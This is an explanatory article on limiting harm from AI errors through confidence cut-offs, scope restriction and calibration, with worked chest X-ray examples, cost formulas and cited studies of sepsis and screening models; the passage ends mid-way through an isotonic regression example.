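# Confidence Thresholds and Scope Restriction: Limiting the Harm of AI Errors in Safety-Relevant Decisions

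## Two ways to limit what an AI system decides

Hospitals, banks, police forces and vehicle makers use AI systems that are sometimes wrong, in work where a wrong answer can injure someone or deprive them of their liberty. One response is to build a better system, and another is to let the system decide fewer things.

An organisation can limit what an AI system decides in two main ways. The first is a confidence threshold. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output, a number meant to rise with the chance that the output is correct, and the organisation acts on the output automatically only if the score passes the threshold. The second is scope restriction. The organisation writes down in advance which situations, people, inputs and actions the system may handle, and keeps everything else away from it. Both methods leave some cases without an automatic decision. These go to a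 fallback, which may be a person, a second system, a cautious default or, for a machine that moves, a safe stop.

The cut-off originated in machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the office-machine company Burroughs, described a character reader with a "rejection channel" for ambiguous print. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) showed how errors fall as rejections rise. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Much of the vocabulary for written scope limits comes from driving automation. SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) adopted "operational design domain" as its preferred term for many uses of the older "driving mode".

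### One X-ray, step by step

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. If the model's output is "present", the hospital alerts the emergency team. If it is "clear", the hospital files the image and no doctor reads it. The hospital uses the model only for this diagnosis, and only on frontal X-rays of adults from two makes of scanner, because it tested the model on images of that kind.

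A 54-year-old woman arrives with chest pain and has an X-ray. Before the model runs, a short program checks her age, the X-ray view and the make of scanner against the list of permitted cases. This is the scope check, and it doesn't analyze her lungs. Her case is permitted, so the image goes to the model, which returns "clear" with a score of 0.93. The score is above the hospital's cut-off of 0.90, so the hospital files the image.

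With a score of 0.81, the system would have declined the case and sent the image to a radiologist's queue. Researchers also use "abstain", "reject" or "defer" for this step. A declined case has not been cleared, so if the hospital files unread images with cleared ones, it in effect turns every doubtful case into a negative result, which the cut-off is meant to prevent.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes the same pipeline for machine learning in general. The model takes an input and produces a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty, and a selection rule either returns the prediction or rejects the case. The hospital adds a scope check before this pipeline.

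A system can have more than one cut-off. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* gives an example with three tiers: outputs above 95% proceed automatically, those between 70% and 95% may trigger further validation or human review, and those below 70% get extensive oversight or a conservative default. These figures are only illustrative, and an organisation has to set its own cut-offs based on the harm an error would do and the resources a review would take. It also has to check the scores against outcomes before assuming they are calibrated, meaning that outputs scored 0.93 are right 93 times in 100.

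### The same system on 1,000 cases

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 chest X-rays and later learns the correct diagnosis for each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI decides "present" | 54 | 32 | 86 |
| AI decides "clear" | 6 | 608 | 614 |
| Declined: score below the cut-off | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Excluded: outside the scope | 10 | 90 | 100 |
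| **Total** | **100** | **900** | **1,000** |

The base rate is how common the condition is among the cases that arrive, in this hospital 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Coverage is the share of all cases that the AI decides: 700 in 1,000, or 70%. (Denominators vary. Pugnana (2024), in *Topics in Selective Prediction*, defines coverage over the inputs a model receives, which would leave out the 100 excluded images and give 78%.)

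The AI makes 38 errors in 700 decisions. Of these, 32 are false positives (alarms about healthy patients) and 6 are false negatives (missed collapses). Its selective error rate, which excludes the cases it did not decide, is therefore 5.4%.

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system catches, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it correctly clears, here 608 of 640, or 95%. Both figures again describe only the decided cases. The AI found 54 of all 100 patients with a collapsed lung, so it would be misleading for a hospital to advertise "90% sensitivity" without mentioning the 40 patients whose cases the AI did not decide.

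A single error rate is a poor substitute for this pair. A program that marked every image "clear" would be wrong on only 10% of them, but it would find nobody. The two kinds of error are also rarely equally serious. Chow made this point about misread characters in the 1957 paper that Agrawala reprinted, noting that registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine. This is presumably because somebody will notice an asterisk in a sum of money.

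How far anyone can trust an alarm depends on the base rate. In the table, 54 of the 86 alarms are real, or 63%. If the same model were used in a screening clinic where one patient in a hundred has a collapsed lung, with the same cut-off, sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 decided cases would produce 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones. Only 15% of alarms would then be real.

Suppose the hospital had made the model answer on the 200 declined images and it had got 50 wrong, with 12 missed collapses and 38 false alarms. The error rate over all 900 images in scope would then have been 88 in 900, or 9.8%. The cut-off lowers the error rate to 5.4% on the 700 images the model answers, but the hospital also loses 150 correct answers. Chow described this tradeoff in 1970. Rejection removes some would-be errors and some would-be correct answers, seldom in equal numbers. Under the best possible rejection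 rule, the first rejections prevent the most errors per rejection, and removing the last few errors takes a great many rejections.

A selective error rate means little without the coverage beside it, because a system that declines every case never makes an error. Pugnana sets out two ways to state the problem properly. One fixes the highest acceptable error rate and maximizes coverage, and the other fixes the coverage and minimizes the error rate.

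### What each lever relies on

A confidence cut-off works case by case, using a score that the system itself produces, so nobody has to foresee which images will be difficult. But the score usually comes from the same model as the output, so whatever causes an error in the output may well distort the score too. The Alan Turing Institute lists among the technique's limitations that high-confidence predictions can still be wrong or harmful, particularly on inputs unlike the training data or where the model has a systematic bias that the score does not reflect.

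A scope limit relies on facts that people choose beforehand and that someone can often check without the model, such as the patient's age in the record. The age limit holds however high the score is. But the rule excludes easy cases along with hard ones (the model might well have got most of the 100 excluded images right), and it does nothing about difficult cases of a permitted kind.

Two errors show the difference. In the first, an adult's X-ray from a permitted scanner has a faint line near the top of the lung, which could be the edge of a collapsed lung or only a fold of skin. The model wrongly returns "clear" with a score of 0.62. The scope check passes the image because it meets every condition on the list. The score is below the cut-off, however, so a radiologist reviews the image.

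In the second case, the patient is four years old. The model, which was trained on data from adults, wrongly returns "clear" with a score of 0.97. Only a cut-off above 0.97 would stop this error, and the hospital could not accept one that high because the system would also decline a large share of ordinary cases. The age limit prevents the error by excluding the patient before the model runs.

The age limit helps only if somebody thought of age. Researchers have therefore built detectors that compare each new input with the training data and withhold a prediction when the two look too different. Pugnana calls this novelty rejection, as distinct from the ambiguity rejection that a confidence cut-off performs, and cites a healthcare system that used it to avoid predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. Such a detector combines elements of both methods. It checks whether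 a case is the kind the system was built for, but it does so with its own score and cut-off, and that score can also be wrong.

Some scope limits are harder to check than a date of birth. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the later edition of the driving standard, gives the example of a vehicle that may operate only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A map position, a clock and a speedometer are enough to check those conditions. Another of its examples is a motorway system that requires clearly visible lane lines, where the vehicle must rely on its own sensors to detect that the lines have faded. Guidance from the University of York on autonomous vehicles therefore makes it a separate requirement that the vehicle detect when the defined conditions no longer hold, in addition to operating safely within them. A scope limit becomes a less independent check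 on a system as it relies more on that system's own perception.

If an organisation uses both methods, it makes sense to check scope first. When nobody has tested the system on a certain kind of image, there is no evidence that its confidence scores for those images are reliable, so a high score is little reason to let the system decide the case.

### The errors that remain, and the cases that move

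Neither method improves the model. The 38 errors in the table were made on permitted images with passing scores, so they pass both checks. To reduce them, the hospital would have to raise the cut-off, narrow the scope or get a better model.

The other 300 cases also still need a decision. Pugnana mentions that rejected cases can go to human experts or to a more complex model that uses additional, costlier information. Either can also err, so the hospital's patients are exposed to those errors as well as the AI's. Suppose the radiologists miss one collapsed lung in ten. They would then miss 4 of the 40 that reach them, which with the AI's 6 makes 10 missed patients. Without the cut-off, the AI would have missed 18 and the radiologists 1, for a total of 19. On this assumption, the cut-off nearly halves the misses.

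But the declined images are the hard ones, and the radiologists' average performance probably overestimates how well they would do on them. If the radiologists missed 12 of the 30 declined collapses, they would do as badly as the model would have done, and the cut-off would have added 200 images to their workload without preventing any missed collapses. Whether the cut-off helps therefore depends partly on how well the fallback handles the cases it receives, which the model's test results don't measure.

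How long a decision can wait also matters. An X-ray can wait in a queue, at some risk to the patient, but a car on a motorway cannot. The 2016 edition of SAE International's standard describes one class of system that asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do so. Systems in a more automated class must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help. The standard's example is a vehicle in a city centre that suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and summons assistance. Stopping reduces the risk, but a car parked on the shoulder of a busy road is still in some danger.

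## Setting the cut-off from the costs of error and review

Whether a cut-off of 0.90 is cautious or reckless depends on the costs of errors and reviews. The hospital would have a radiologist read every image if reviews were free and always correct, and would have no reason to pay for any review if errors did no harm. In a 1970 paper, Chow derived the best cut-off between these extremes, and later cost-based methods mostly extend that result.

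### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs L, that a review costs r, and that reviewers are always right. Let p be the probability that the system's output is correct. If the organisation acts on the output, it loses L with probability 1 − p, which comes to (1 − p) × L on average. If it sends the case to a reviewer, it pays r. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < r, or equivalently p > 1 − r/L.

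If an error costs $2,000 and a review costs $20, the cut-off is 1 − 20/2,000 = 0.99. An output with a 98% chance of being correct has an expected loss of $40, so a $20 review is worthwhile. At 99.5%, the expected loss is only $10, so the organisation should act on the output without review.

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of declining to c, which gives a cut-off of 1 − c. The paper considers only values of c below 0.5. On a yes/no question, a system that picks the more likely answer is right at least half the time, so declining would never be worthwhile if it cost more than half as much as an error.

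Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a share e of cases wrong, a review costs r + e × L on average. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) also suggests a cost made up of a fixed fee plus a charge when the expert is wrong. Acting is now cheaper when (1 − p) × L < r + e × L, so the cut-off becomes 1 − e − r/L. With e = 0.03, it falls from 0.99 to 0.96. An answer that is 97% likely to be right is already as reliable as the reviewer's, so there is no reason to pay $20 for a review.

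In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove a general rule for a model that can pass cases to a second model. The first model should pass on a case only if the second model's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of passing the case on. When that cost is zero, the best policy is to use whichever model is more likely to be right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives the same rule for choosing among several experts.

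The e in the formula is the reviewer's error rate on the case at hand, so using an average rate can give the wrong cut-off. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a fixed cut-off is optimal if the fallback (here, the reviewer) is equally reliable on every case, but can fail if the fallback is good at some cases and bad at others. If radiologists err on 3% of ordinary images but 20% of blurred ones, the right cut-off is 0.96 for ordinary images and 0.79 for blurred ones. A hospital that used 0.96 for both would send a blurred image with a score of 0.85 to radiologists, who are more likely than the model to get it wrong.

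### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far, every error has been treated as equally harmful. The calculation now uses C_FN for the harm from a false negative and C_FP for the harm from a false positive. From here on, p is the probability that the condition is present, not the probability that the output is correct.

If no reviewer is available, the system must either clear the patient, at an expected cost of p × C_FN, or raise the alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where p is the probability that the patient is ill. The alarm is cheaper when p exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). If a miss (C_FN) costs $10,000 and a false alarm (C_FP) costs $200, the threshold is 200/10,200, or about 0.02. The system should then raise the alarm even for a patient who is almost 98% likely to be healthy, because one miss costs as much as 50 false alarms.

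Sending the case to a reviewer is a third option, which costs r. Clearing the patient is cheaper than a review when p × C_FN < r, so the lower cut-off is r/C_FN. Raising the alarm is cheaper than a review when (1 − p) × C_FP < r, so the upper cut-off is 1 − r/C_FP. With r = $20, the system should clear patients below 0.002, raise the alarm above 0.9 and send everyone in between to a radiologist.

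| Probability of the condition | Cost of clearing | Cost of an alarm | Cost of a review | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.001 | $10 | $200 | $20 | Clear |
| 0.01 | $100 | $198 | $20 | Review |
| 0.50 | $5,000 | $100 | $20 | Review |
| 0.95 | $9,500 | $10 | $20 | Alarm |

The patient in the second row is 99% likely to be healthy but still needs a review. A hospital with a single confidence cut-off of 0.90 would have cleared her. At these costs, "clear" requires 99.8% confidence and "present" only 90%, so no single confidence cut-off is right for both answers. The middle zone also depends on cheap reviews. If a review cost more than about $196, it would never be the best option, and the single cut-off of 0.02 would apply again.

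Reviewer errors can lower the upper cut-off substantially. Suppose the radiologists miss one case in ten and raise no false alarms. A review then costs $20 plus p × $1,000. The lower cut-off hardly changes, but the upper one falls from 0.9 to 0.15. Above 15%, raising the alarm immediately is cheaper than a review that might miss a real case.

### Treatment thresholds and decision curves

Doctors have had a version of the three-zone rule for decades, with a diagnostic test in place of the reviewer. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and otherwise test and base treatment on the result. Both thresholds depend on the reliability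 and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

The derivation treats the test's sensitivity and specificity as fixed. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that many tests return a number, and that the best cut-off for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Doctors who ignore this will test too little. Something similar probably holds for human reviewers, who can demand less evidence when the model's probability is already high.

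Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006. It uses the threshold to infer how bad one error is relative to the other. If a doctor would order a biopsy for suspected prostate cancer at a risk of 10% but no lower, the odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains how to compare tests by their net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus the product of the share who are false positives and the odds at the threshold.

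In their hypothetical study, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer, and a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Among 100 men, the test gives 4 true positives and 9 false positives. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 4 − 9/9, or 3 true positives per 100 men, while the net benefit of a biopsy for everyone is 10 − 90/9, or zero. At a 5% threshold, where a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the net benefit is 3.5 with the test and 5.3 with a biopsy for everyone, so a doctor who worries that much about missing a cancer should biopsy every man without using the test.

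A decision curve plots these figures across a range of thresholds. People who disagree about the cost ratio can then check whether one option is best at every ratio any of them considers reasonable. This is useful because the ratio varies between clinicians and between patients, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls it "typically subjective". Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with school-age children, who wants any lethal cancer found early, with an older patient whose doctor doubts that early detection would help. A doctor can treat the two differently, but an automatic system with one cut-off applies the same ratio to both.

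The threshold also depends on what an alarm leads to. In another of their examples, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a side effect as harmful as a heart attack, so it is worth taking only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A hospital that adopts a better treatment may therefore need a new cut-off even if the model and the patients stay the same.

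### How operators choose in practice

Few operators set the cut-off from costs, which are usually unknown in practical applications, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). They fix some other quantity instead, and that choice implies a cost ratio even if nobody calculates it.

Some operators set the cut-off by fixing the sensitivity, the share of cases the software should catch. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) tested software from the South Korean company VUNO that looks for three diseases in photographs of the retina. It used preset cut-offs meant to catch 99% of cases, on the grounds that screening programmes generally regard misses as more serious than false alarms. That reasoning doesn't specify how much more serious a miss is. Suppose that lowering the cut-off to catch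 one more case adds 50 false alarms. An operator who accepts this treats a miss as at least as bad as 50 false alarms. Where the disease is a tenth as common, catching one more case adds about 500 false alarms, so an operator who keeps the 99% target there is treating a miss as ten times as serious, probably without meaning to.

Fixing the false alarm rate instead makes the system miss as many cases as it must to stay under the limit, however serious each miss is. The number of false alarms also grows with volume. A limit of one per 1,000 healthy people allows one every other day at a clinic that checks 500 people daily, and 100 a day in a system that checks 100,000.

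Others start from the number of cases their reviewers can handle. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the clinical team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto picks a cut-off after seeing the number of alerts, the share that are true and the sensitivity (the share of cases caught) at several options. In the paper's hypothetical example, each alert recommends a palliative care consultation for a patient at risk of dying. Lowering the cut-off from 0.586 to 0.192 raises the share of cases caught from 19% to 75%, but it also raises the number of alerts from about 7 to about 49 a month and lowers the share that are true from just over half to 31%.

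In their figures, the lower cut-off finds 115 more true cases over ten months than the higher one and adds 307 false alerts. A team that prefers the higher cut-off is therefore treating a missed case as less than 2.7 times as bad as a false alert. That may be right if specialists are very scarce, but a team that looks only at its workload could make this judgement about dying children without noticing.

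*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that an intensive care unit agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day and tolerates two alerts daily, so at most 1.7% of the 120 daily scores may trigger an alert. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that such a cap is equivalent to setting some cost of review. That cost rises when there are more patients for the same staff, so a patient who would be reviewed on a quiet day might not be reviewed on a busy one.

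The easiest option is to use a default cut-off. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* (2026) describes a model that looks for narrowed heart arteries and is deployed with a cut-off of 0.50, which users can change. If the score is a probability, a cut-off of 0.50 implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Another default, the Youden index, picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* (2026) cites the criticism that this ignores clinical consequences. The index still implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, by a factor equal to the odds against having the disease. A miss counts as 9 times as bad when 10% of patients have the disease, and 99 times as bad when 1% do.

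### Defaults that do not transfer

A vendor's default cut-off reflects the vendor's costs and test patients, and it can work badly elsewhere. Epic, a US maker of health-record software, sells a model that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a cut-off of 25 for initial evaluation and left the final choice to each health system.

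*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, which 731 hospitals use, on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. All four had already tuned the model to their own patients, but the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. A cut-off of 25 would therefore have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, and more than 60% at Emory but with more false alarms. At the scores that caught 60% of cases, the share of alarms that were true ranged from 13% to 26% across the four systems.

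The best cut-off can depend as much on the equipment as on the hospital. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) found that the best cut-off for one breast-screening system was 16 on Philips machines, 30 on GE and 37 on Siemens. Using a separate cut-off for each device reduced the share of flagged scans from 18.6% to 12.7% without reducing the number of cancers detected.

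Buyers often cannot find out how a developer chose a cut-off. *Limited External Validation and Uncertain Clinical Utility of Prediction Models* (2026), a systematic review of models for one form of tuberculosis, found that researchers were inconsistent in reporting how they selected thresholds. One model had a published cut-off of 0.657 with no explicit link to its validation results. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that clinical performance studies were available at clearance for only 505 of 903 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, and a device with such a study may still have no explanation of its cut-off. Microsoft advises designers to find the threshold beyond which failure is more likely or has worse consequences, and to switch to a fallback when the system reaches it, but gives no method for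 calculating that threshold.

### What the calculation assumes

Setting the cut-off this way requires someone to state the costs. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, note that choosing a cost of abstention is "not straightforward" and depends heavily on context. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that errors and reviews may be measured in different units, such as injuries and hours of work. An organisation can set a target error rate or a target coverage instead, but Franc and colleagues prove that both targets lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a single cut-off on expected loss, so the target still implies a cost. A rough explicit estimate may be better than an implicit one. If L could be anything from $1,000 to $4,000, the cut-off lies between 0.98 and 0.995, and the organisation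 can count how many cases fall in that range before deciding whether to debate the value of L.

The costs also fall on different people, since the hospital pays the $20 and the patient bears most of the $10,000. If the hospital counted only its own expected loss from a miss, say $500 in legal claims, it would clear patients with a risk of up to 4% instead of 0.2%. Yan and colleagues describe a milder case within one hospital, where a lower cut-off saves specialists' time by having the patient's main team sift through more alerts. In police face matching, a false match harms an innocent person, so disputes over the cut-off are partly about whose losses to count.

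Adding up the harm from errors case by case treats them as separate events. Correlation between errors does not change their expected number, but it can change the harm they do. Fifty missed collapses in one week, from one faulty scanner, may do more damage than fifty spread over a year, because the wards have to treat all the deteriorating patients at once. When a system scores the same patient repeatedly, the number of false alarms also depends on the unit being counted. Tuttle and colleagues found 6 false alerts from the Epic model for every true one when they counted hospital stays, and 24 when they counted individual predictions. A hospital that counts false alarms per patient will therefore set a different cut-off from one that counts them per alert.

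Expected cost is least convincing as a basis for the cut-off where a rare error could be catastrophic. Suppose one error in 10,000 causes a disaster that costs $10 million. This adds $1,000 to the average cost of an error, so L rises from $2,000 to $3,000 and the cut-off from 0.99 to about 0.993. If the true frequency is one in 1,000, L is $12,000 and the cut-off should be about 0.998. Nobody can measure such a frequency before deployment, so the cut-off depends largely on a guess. Averaging also allows enough small savings on reviews to outweigh a disaster, which many people would reject even if it lowered the expected cost.

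An organisation can add hard constraints and minimise costs within them, but this works better for some constraints than for others. A ceiling on the average error rate still permits risky individual cases, because the optimal rule that Franc and colleagues derive accepts cases above the target as long as easy ones bring the average down. A system could meet a 1% ceiling with 900 cases at a risk of 0.5% and 100 at a risk of 5%. To guard against a catastrophe, the constraint has to apply to every case. For example, a scope limit could stop the system from ever clearing a certain kind of patient automatically, whatever the score, and it would require no estimate of how often disasters happen.

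Finally, all of these formulas treat the score as a probability. The score can be somewhat inaccurate as long as it falls on the right side of the cut-off. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that, with a cut-off of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probability estimates contain errors. Epic's sepsis score, for instance, is not an absolute probability, so a hospital whose costs imply an alarm at a 2% risk can't just set the cut-off to 2. It would first have to find out how often patients with each score later develop sepsis.

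## When a score can be read as a probability

The cost formulas require a probability, but the number between 0 and 1 that most AI systems output may not be one.

### How to measure calibration

A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

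where Ŷ is the system's answer, Y is the right answer and P̂ is the score. Among all cases with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% of the answers should be correct.

This definition pools all the answers a system can give. Suppose a lung model is right on 99% of its "clear" outputs scored 0.95 but on only 75% of its "present" outputs scored 0.95. If "clear" is five times as common at that score, the model is right 95% of the time overall and meets the definition. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, a large comparison of recalibration methods, call this "top-class" calibration. They distinguish it from full calibration, where the probability given to each possible answer matches how often that answer is correct. A hospital with separate cut-offs for clearing patients and raising alarms needs full calibration.

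Nobody can check the definition at every exact score, because hardly any two cases share a score of 0.9137. Researchers therefore group the scores into bins. They take cases that the model did not train on and whose right answers are known, sort them by score, and calculate the average score and the share correct in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average score. For a calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal, and for an overconfident one they lie below it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases and three bins:

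| Scores | Cases | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50–0.70 | 200 | 0.62 | 116 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 300 | 0.82 | 228 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 500 | 0.96 | 470 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − average score|

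For the table, this is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.036. The scores are off by 3.6 percentage points on average, and in this example the error is always overconfidence.

### A good average with a bad cut-off

An organisation that acts only on high scores should care mostly about the gap between score and accuracy among those scores, and the ECE can be very small even when that gap is serious. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated except that 2% of cases get a score of 0.99 and only 90% of those answers are right. The error rate for those cases is 10% instead of 1%, but they add only 0.0018 to the ECE (a gap of 0.09 times a weight of 0.02). Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and dataset, and only one had an ECE that low, even after recalibration.

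If a hospital with a cut-off of 0.99 handles 100,000 cases a year, 2,000 outputs pass the cut-off and 200 of those are wrong, compared with the 20 errors the scores implied. If each error costs $2,000 and each review costs $20, acting on one of these outputs without review costs $200 on average, ten times as much as reviewing it.

The same thing can happen at the bottom of the scale, where gaps look even smaller. In the earlier example, the hospital cleared patients whose probability of a collapsed lung was below 0.002. If 1% of patients scored 0.001 have the condition, the gap is only 0.009, but clearing each of them costs $100 on average instead of $10.

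For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. *MLHNet-Lung*, a paper on a classifier for lung CT scans, reports an ECE of 0.041 and a maximum calibration error of 0.092. It also reports six wrong answers with scores above 0.70. In its top bin, which runs from 0.80 to 1.00, the average score was 0.964 and 97.3% of answers were correct. These results are reassuring for the bin as a whole, but a hospital considering a cut-off of 0.95 or 0.99 would need the results above that score.

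Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half the cases in the top bin score 0.91 and are right 93% of the time, and the other half score 0.99 and are right 97% of the time, both averages are 0.95 and the measured gap is zero. But the cases scored 0.99 are wrong three times as often as their score implies. This is one reason that, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, the ECE tends to understate miscalibration.

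The ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable. Berta and colleagues prefer to compare recalibration methods by proper scoring rules, on which a forecaster does best by giving the true probabilities. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It gets worse if the probabilities are off or if the model cannot tell cases apart, so it is a better overall measure than the ECE. But it still averages over all cases, and to judge a cut-off, an organisation has to look at the cases just above it.

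### Why networks are often overconfident

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on a task that involved sorting small photographs into 100 categories. The deeper network was more accurate, but its scores were well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the old network.

The training objective partly explains this. Training usually minimises the log loss, −ln(probability given to the right answer). The loss is 0.105 when the right answer gets a probability of 0.9, and 0.001 when it gets 0.999. Once a large network gets nearly every training example right, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. It still makes mistakes on new images, and it is now confident about those too. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them rose. Guo and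 colleagues also found worse calibration in wider networks and in networks with a weaker penalty on large weights, though they didn't claim to have shown causation.

This finding is still widely cited as a general fact about neural networks, but it no longer holds in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) checked newer designs and found that accuracy and calibration had improved together. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found the opposite error in a later generation. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the ConvNeXt network was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094 because its scores were too low. The Vision Transformer, an older design, was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (an ECE of 0.038).

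The causes of miscalibration remain unsettled. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that fitting the training data too closely is the classical explanation for overconfidence, but that theoretical work on simpler models finds no steady increase in miscalibration as models grow. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data and training methods as possible reasons for the underconfidence, but did not separate their effects.

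An organisation therefore has to measure whether its own model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model is overconfident, the organisation will act on too many wrong answers. If it is underconfident, reviewers will receive many cases that the model could have handled safely, which is usually less harmful but can still overwhelm a small team.

### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Developers usually correct a model's calibration after training. They leave the model unchanged, collect a calibration set of new cases with known answers, and fit a function that converts the model's scores into ones that better match how often it is right. The cases have to be new because a model is right about nearly all of its training examples, so a function fitted to those would leave high scores uncorrected even when they are too high for new cases.

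**Temperature scaling** divides a network's raw outputs, called logits, by a single number, T, before a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. The network produces one logit for each possible answer, and softmax exponentiates each one and divides the result by the total of all the results. Scaling can change the probabilities, but never which answer has the highest one. For example, with two possible answers and logits of 4 and 0, the first answer gets a probability of 0.98 without scaling. With T = 2, the logits become 2 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.88.

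The developer picks the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the calibration set. In Guo and colleagues' test, this single number cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. For ConvNeXt, it cut the ECE from 0.094 to 0.016.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is one best T as long as the model makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks, and the fit pushes every score towards 1. A small set of easy cases could therefore make an overconfident model even more overconfident. They mention forbidding values of T below 1 as one remedy, but this would also prevent the method from correcting an underconfident model.

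**Platt scaling** is for yes/no questions. It takes a raw score z, such as the model's log-odds that the condition is present, and fits two numbers, a and b. The new probability is

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

The parameter a stretches or compresses the scores, as a temperature does, and the offset b moves them all up or down. In tests on 104 yes/no datasets, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that scaling with an offset did noticeably better than temperature scaling.

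The offset is useful for rare conditions. Developers often discard most of the healthy cases from the training data so that they don't far outnumber the cases of disease. If they keep one healthy case in ten, the odds of disease in the training data are ten times the real odds, and a model that learns those data perfectly will give log-odds that are too high by ln 10, or about 2.3. Setting a to 1 and b to −2.3 removes this error, which temperature scaling alone cannot do.

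But some software fits Platt scaling to the model's probabilities instead of its log-odds. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) shows that this version cannot properly calibrate even a perfect model trained on such thinned-out data. The scores usually still improve because they were so far off initially, so a developer can easily miss the problem.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It takes the calibration cases in order of score, each marked 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Wherever an earlier value is higher than a later one, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. Take five cases:

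| Score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer right? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

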